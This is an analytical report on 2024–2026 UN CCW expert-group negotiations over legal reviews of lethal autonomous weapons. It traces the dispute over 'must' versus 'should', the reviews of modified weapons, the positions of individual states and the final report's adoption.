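The item on modified weapons is new to the rolling text since July 2024 and partly answers Damico's question about when a state should review a weapon again. Under it, states should review any further development or modification that significantly affects how LAWS identify, select and engage targets, or what effects they are likely to have. In 2018 the Group used "must" instead of "should", but only for changes that significantly alter how a state uses a weapon. The new threshold is broader, so a software update that changes which vehicles a system recognises as targets would meet it even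 if forces go on using the system in the same way.

The item does not specify who or what makes the change, so it could include a system that alters itself by learning. Box III addresses this problem more directly by recommending that states prevent a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. However, the review of a modified weapon covers only IHL, while the original review covers all international law.

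In their Lieber Institute survey of states' submissions up to 2023, Sanders and Cavdarski found six recurring themes on reviews. Box IV now covers information sharing and modified weapons, which were among the six, but it does not address two others, the standards that reviews should meet and the independence of reviewers.

### Obligation or recommendation

The most contested feature of the December text is the chapeau of Box IV, the opening words that govern all the items below it. Under the chapeau, states, "in addition to their legal obligations, should" take the listed measures, the first of which is to conduct legal reviews. Taken literally, this wording places reviews outside states' legal obligations, which is odd for parties to Additional Protocol I because they are already legally obliged to review new weapons.

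A more charitable reading is that the phrase protects existing duties, so that no party can argue that "should" has replaced the "must" in its treaty. The history of the text supports this reading. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns Over Elements*, Acheson (2026) reports that in den Bosch reorganised Box IV because of concerns that it diluted existing obligations. The wording also suits states outside the Protocol, as does the opening phrase of Guiding Principle (e).

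Still, the Group could have used a stronger verb, as it did in Box V of the same text, where states "must" ensure effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL. The text therefore makes the duty to investigate a possible violation firmer than the duty to review the weapon beforehand.

In den Bosch presented the December version at an online consultation on 28 January 2026. According to Acheson, a few participants, whom she does not name, objected that the text treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations rather than obligations. The consultation was for observers, a category that includes states outside the CCW, international organisations and civil society groups, so the objections did not come from governments that could block consensus. Most participants welcomed the text as a good basis for negotiations.

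Some CCW parties preferred to build on existing law. Ten states, including the original six, submitted draft articles under the same title in 2024. In a statement to the UN that year, the United States said that IHL "already provides the applicable framework" for LAWS and that states should spell out how it applies to them. That position allows for guidance on reviews but gives little reason to create a new duty to conduct or disclose them.

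In these reactions to the rolling text, no state is on record as asking for compulsory disclosure of reviews. The closest demand in January 2026 concerned a different paragraph, which would let states keep prohibited LAWS for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch said he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. One participant replied that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations, and asked him to delete the paragraph.

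## The September 2026 report: who wanted the paragraph stronger or weaker

In the last week of its mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the Group argued over whether to write that states "must" conduct legal reviews and whether to require reviews for modified weapons. It argued very little over the exchange of information about reviews. The paragraph on reviews still contained "must" at Friday's formal session, shortly before the Group adopted its report by consensus.

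The fullest public account of the week is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of session transcripts. Speech-recognition software produces the transcripts, which are not official records and often omit the letters of sub-paragraphs.

### From "should" to "must"

The December 2025 draft only recommended reviews, as a step that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". On 4 March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the Group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" because it wanted the measures in that part of the text to become legal rules. It added that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes reviews a legal obligation.

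The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version of the rolling text on 5 June and made it part of a draft final report on 7 July. On 11 August he sent out further suggestions on the wording, which the CCW parties discussed at three informal consultations before the session opened. The paragraph on reviews was number 39 in these suggestions, and by the time delegates debated it in September it had three parts:

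- Under the chapeau, states "must" take the measures listed below it, as appropriate across the life cycle of LAWS and in accordance with their obligations under international law.
- Sub-paragraph (a) covered legal reviews in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of LAWS. Its second sentence encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily.
- Sub-paragraph (b) covered reviews of existing LAWS after further development or modification.

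According to the United Nations transcript, two speakers asked the chair on Wednesday 2 September to take out "as appropriate". Peru did not want anyone to read the phrase as withdrawing an existing duty. Utrecht University, which also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, considered it redundant because the two sub-paragraphs already indicate when a review is due. The university welcomed "must", since most states have a legal duty to conduct reviews.

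In den Bosch dropped the phrase from the revised draft he presented on Thursday morning. He told delegates he had amended the paragraph to address "concerns over varying national obligations", according to the United Nations. Under the new wording, states had to act "in accordance with their obligations under applicable international law".

The paragraph also became number 38, because in den Bosch had deleted the old paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Germany, Ireland and several others regretted the deletion.

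Under the deleted paragraph 34, a legal review that found a weapon unlawful during its development would have given the state a reason to stop making it. The remaining prohibitions dealt with use, which left open the gap that Acheson complained about in 2023.

In den Bosch faced the same choice of verbs on reviews as on manufacturing. Most states already have a treaty duty to review weapons, so he could keep "must" and tie it to whatever obligations each state has, which he could not do on manufacturing.

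### What each state wanted

Delegates went through the revised draft paragraph by paragraph on Thursday afternoon. The table combines the positions they took then, taken from the UN transcript, with those from Wednesday afternoon.

| State | The duty to review: chapeau and (a) | Modified weapons: (b) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Delete "must" | Could not accept it |
| Russia | No comment | Delete it |
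| Türkiye | Restore "as appropriate" and drop the words taken from Article 36 | No comment |
| India | Insert "existing" before "obligations" | No comment |
| United Kingdom | Bring (a) closer to Guiding Principle (e) | Keep it, with clearer wording |
| Switzerland | Do not go below the 2019 principle | No comment |
| Panama | Keep "must" | Keep it |
| Peru | Delete "as appropriate" | Keep it |
| Ukraine | Keep the obligation | Keep it, possibly reworded |
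| Spain | Accepts the words from Article 36 | Keep it |
| Brazil | Considers the whole paragraph central | Look at wording the United States had offered earlier |

Mexico and Mozambique also supported the paragraph, and Armenia welcomed keeping reviews in the text. Many other governments, including France, Canada and the Republic of Korea, were ready to accept the whole draft as it stood. Stop Killer Robots had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, willing to start negotiations on the basis of the Group's text. But under the consensus rule, the few states that wanted changes had as much power over the paragraph as all the others together.

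### The objection of states outside the Protocol

Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, made the most detailed objection to the duty. Its delegate pointed out that the phrase "study, development, acquisition or adoption" comes directly from Article 36. Türkiye could not accept language from that treaty in a text meant to reflect a common understanding among all states. The delegate also said that Türkiye had been able to work with "must" only because the paragraph included "as appropriate". Without that qualifier, the paragraph contained an "unconditional obligation" in the treaty's words. Peru and Utrecht University had requested the deletion of "as appropriate" on Wednesday, and the Chair lost Türkiye's agreement on Thursday because of it.

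The United States, also outside the Protocol, wanted to keep the reference to legal obligations but remove the verb "must". The chapeau would then begin "States in accordance with their legal obligations" and go straight to the list of measures. The American delegate argued that this would reflect states' different obligations. Later that afternoon he said that the United States accepted "must" only in sentences that it thought reflected a current legal obligation. This is consistent with its long-standing position that it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. But the change would also have affected parties to the Protocol, because without "must" a reader could take the sentence as a description of what states do.

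India is also outside the Protocol, but it asked only for the word "existing", which would prevent anyone from arguing later that the paragraph itself had created an obligation. Its delegate welcomed the new chapeau, which in India's view made the differences between states' obligations clear. Pakistan, also outside the Protocol, discouraged significant changes to these paragraphs. Being outside the Protocol therefore doesn't explain the objections by itself.

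Panama's delegate replied to Türkiye that the chapeau already dealt with the problem, because it required states to act only under the obligations that apply to them. Panama was right about the drafting, because a state with no duty to review a weapon during its development would not acquire one from a sentence that refers to its own obligations.

Ukraine's defence was more ambitious and probably less reassuring to Türkiye. On Wednesday its delegate noted that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, and concluded that the paragraph would not impose Article 36 on anyone. But he also called reviews an "emerging standard of international law" and said that adopting the paragraph might help this standard develop, whatever instrument it ended up in. A government that wants to avoid new customary obligations has good reason to worry about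 that argument, because customary law forms partly through states' acceptance of a rule.

Switzerland reminded the Group of Guiding Principle (e). Its delegate was willing to study the American proposal but strongly opposed weakening the 2019 language. This was awkward for the objectors, because the CCW parties, including Türkiye and the United States, had endorsed that principle with the same "must" and the same four stages.

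The most likely reason for the change is that the new text had a different purpose. The Guiding Principles were meant to guide the Group's further work, but negotiators could later copy the 2026 paragraphs, which were elements of a possible instrument, into a treaty. On Thursday, India made a similar point about the whole draft when it asked for verbs that would not prejudge the nature of the instrument. The guiding principle also refers to "a new weapon", so a government could endorse it without accepting anything specific to LAWS.

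### Modified weapons

On Wednesday, (b) required states to review any further development or modification that had a "substantial" impact on how existing LAWS identify, select and engage targets, or on their likely effects. The word "substantial" worried Belgium and Mexico. Mozambique and the United Kingdom both suggested "material", which the British delegate described as the more familiar standard in legal reviews. On Thursday, In den Bosch announced that he now used "material" throughout the draft because he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

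This did not satisfy the two main opponents of (b). Russia called a sub-paragraph redundant and wanted to delete it in full. The transcript does not give the sub-paragraph's letter, but Russia almost certainly meant (b), since Spain and Panama had defended (b) against deletion the day before. Unlike the United States, Russia is a party to the Protocol, so it could not object that the duty to review new weapons came from a treaty it had not joined.

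Ukraine had already rejected the claim that (a) and (b) were essentially identical, saying that (a) concerned the development of new systems and (b) the modification of existing ones. Whether (b) is redundant depends on what counts as a new weapon. If a state treats a heavily modified system as new, (a) already covers it. Otherwise, without (b), the state could review a system once and then replace its targeting software without another review. Spain called (b) a safeguard against that kind of omission.

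The American delegate said the United States could not accept (b) and referred to explanations from earlier meetings without repeating them. Brazil recalled that the United States had once offered alternative wording, based on substantial changes to the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use LAWS. In den Bosch agreed to consider that wording as a way to resolve the disagreement.

The American test would probably lead to fewer reviews than the Chair's. Suppose an update lets a system recognise a new type of armoured vehicle. The update changes how the system identifies targets, so it could require a review under the Chair's wording. Under the American wording, the state would have to review the system only if the update also changed where or how forces could lawfully use it. One problem with the American test is that officials would need to do part of a legal review to find out whether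 one was required.

The United Kingdom supported reviewing modified weapons but found two faults in the drafting. Read literally, (b) required a state to check whether the modification itself complied with IHL, when the important question is whether forces can still use the modified system lawfully. Paragraph (b) also covered only IHL, although (a) covered all international law. Utrecht University had noticed the second problem on Wednesday and proposed that states review modified systems for "continued compliance with international law".

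With objections to both the chapeau and (b), in den Bosch set the whole paragraph aside on Thursday and moved on.

### Exchange was not the problem

The United Kingdom gave the only substantial argument about voluntary exchange. On Wednesday its delegate said that the "particular value" of (a) lay in its second sentence, on exchange, because this could build international confidence in the standards states apply to reviews. She therefore saw no loss in keeping the first sentence close to the existing law and to Guiding Principle (e). This was a practical compromise, since states that feared a new duty would get familiar language and the paragraph would still encourage exchange, which the law does not require.

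No delegation spoke against the sentence on exchange that afternoon or on Thursday, and none asked to make exchange compulsory. The United States mentioned minor technical changes to (a) without describing them, so it may have wanted to adjust the sentence. It objected firmly only to "must" and (b).

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that disclosure was a minor issue. In March Stop Killer Robots criticised the chapeau for treating a legal obligation as something extra. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, summarises the calls for strong rules at that session as calls for human control, ethical standards and the protection of civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains no request about exchanging or publishing reviews. The ICRC's priorities were to keep the description of LAWS, the prohibitions, and the requirements on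 human control and testing. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

Some governments did resist outside scrutiny, but mainly over another paragraph, which dealt with what happens after a possible violation. Wednesday's draft of that paragraph required effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. By Thursday, in den Bosch had removed the references to investigation and reporting, explaining that the paragraph no longer interfered in internal matters. Russia still wanted to replace "must" with "are encouraged to", and the United States preferred "need to".

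The dispute over reviews was about the duty to conduct them. Governments had little reason to oppose a voluntary exchange, because any state could decline to take part. Some may still have objected to exchange in private. The consultation of 18 August, which covered the paragraph on reviews, was informal, as was much of the drafting in the final two days.

### The last day

In March, Pakistan's delegate had warned the Group about its habit of settling texts late at night. He recalled the 2023 session, when the Chair asked exhausted delegates at one or two in the morning whether they could live with each passage. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the Group "ended up deleting almost everything from the report". Belgium feared that the Group would repeat this process in 2026.

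The Group did not meet formally on the morning of Friday 4 September. When it did later that day, the paragraph on reviews was number 37, so another paragraph above it had disappeared since Thursday. At that session, Türkiye put its understanding of the text on record. It had prepared the statement for the adoption but delivered it beforehand because the adoption would take place in another room that evening.

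According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was ready to join consensus on the paragraphs agreed so far. Türkiye listed paragraph 37 among those containing "must" and said that such wording reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's obligations. Each state would therefore conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 "in accordance with its own obligations". Türkiye added that accepting these paragraphs did not mean that they reflected customary law. This answers Ukraine's argument about an emerging standard, though Türkiye may not have had that argument in mind.

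Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This was the closest any state came to objecting to disclosure in that week's debates on the text. But the statement applied to the whole report, and sharing source code is very different from describing how a review committee works.

"Must" was therefore still in the text at the last formal session, although the United States had proposed deleting it. What happened to (b) and the sentence on exchange is less clear from the public debates. Türkiye's statement mentions neither, and the Group finished the text in an informal meeting after 7:30 p.m. UNODA (2026) lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

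A week later, Robert in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told the committee that the agreed elements were a solid basis, but complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria did not name the delegations or mention legal reviews, but its complaint fits the debate of 3 September, the day before adoption, when Russia and the United States were still proposing to delete whole provisions.

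### The choice left to the Review Conference

The Group recommended that the Review Conference, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026, endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of discussions would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China supported a new mandate that built on the report but did not specify that it should lead to a treaty.

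The adopted elements could go into either a treaty or a nonbinding text, because the Group had agreed on them without deciding what kind of instrument they were for. Türkiye had said on 4 September that the Group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

A binding instrument could leave the dispute over reviews unsettled. If its drafters copied the chapeau as it stood on 3 September, states would have to conduct reviews only "in accordance with their obligations under applicable international law". A state outside Additional Protocol I could join the new treaty and argue, as Türkiye did, that it had accepted no additional duty to review its weapons. To rule out that argument, the drafters would have to write a duty that does not depend on each state's existing obligations.
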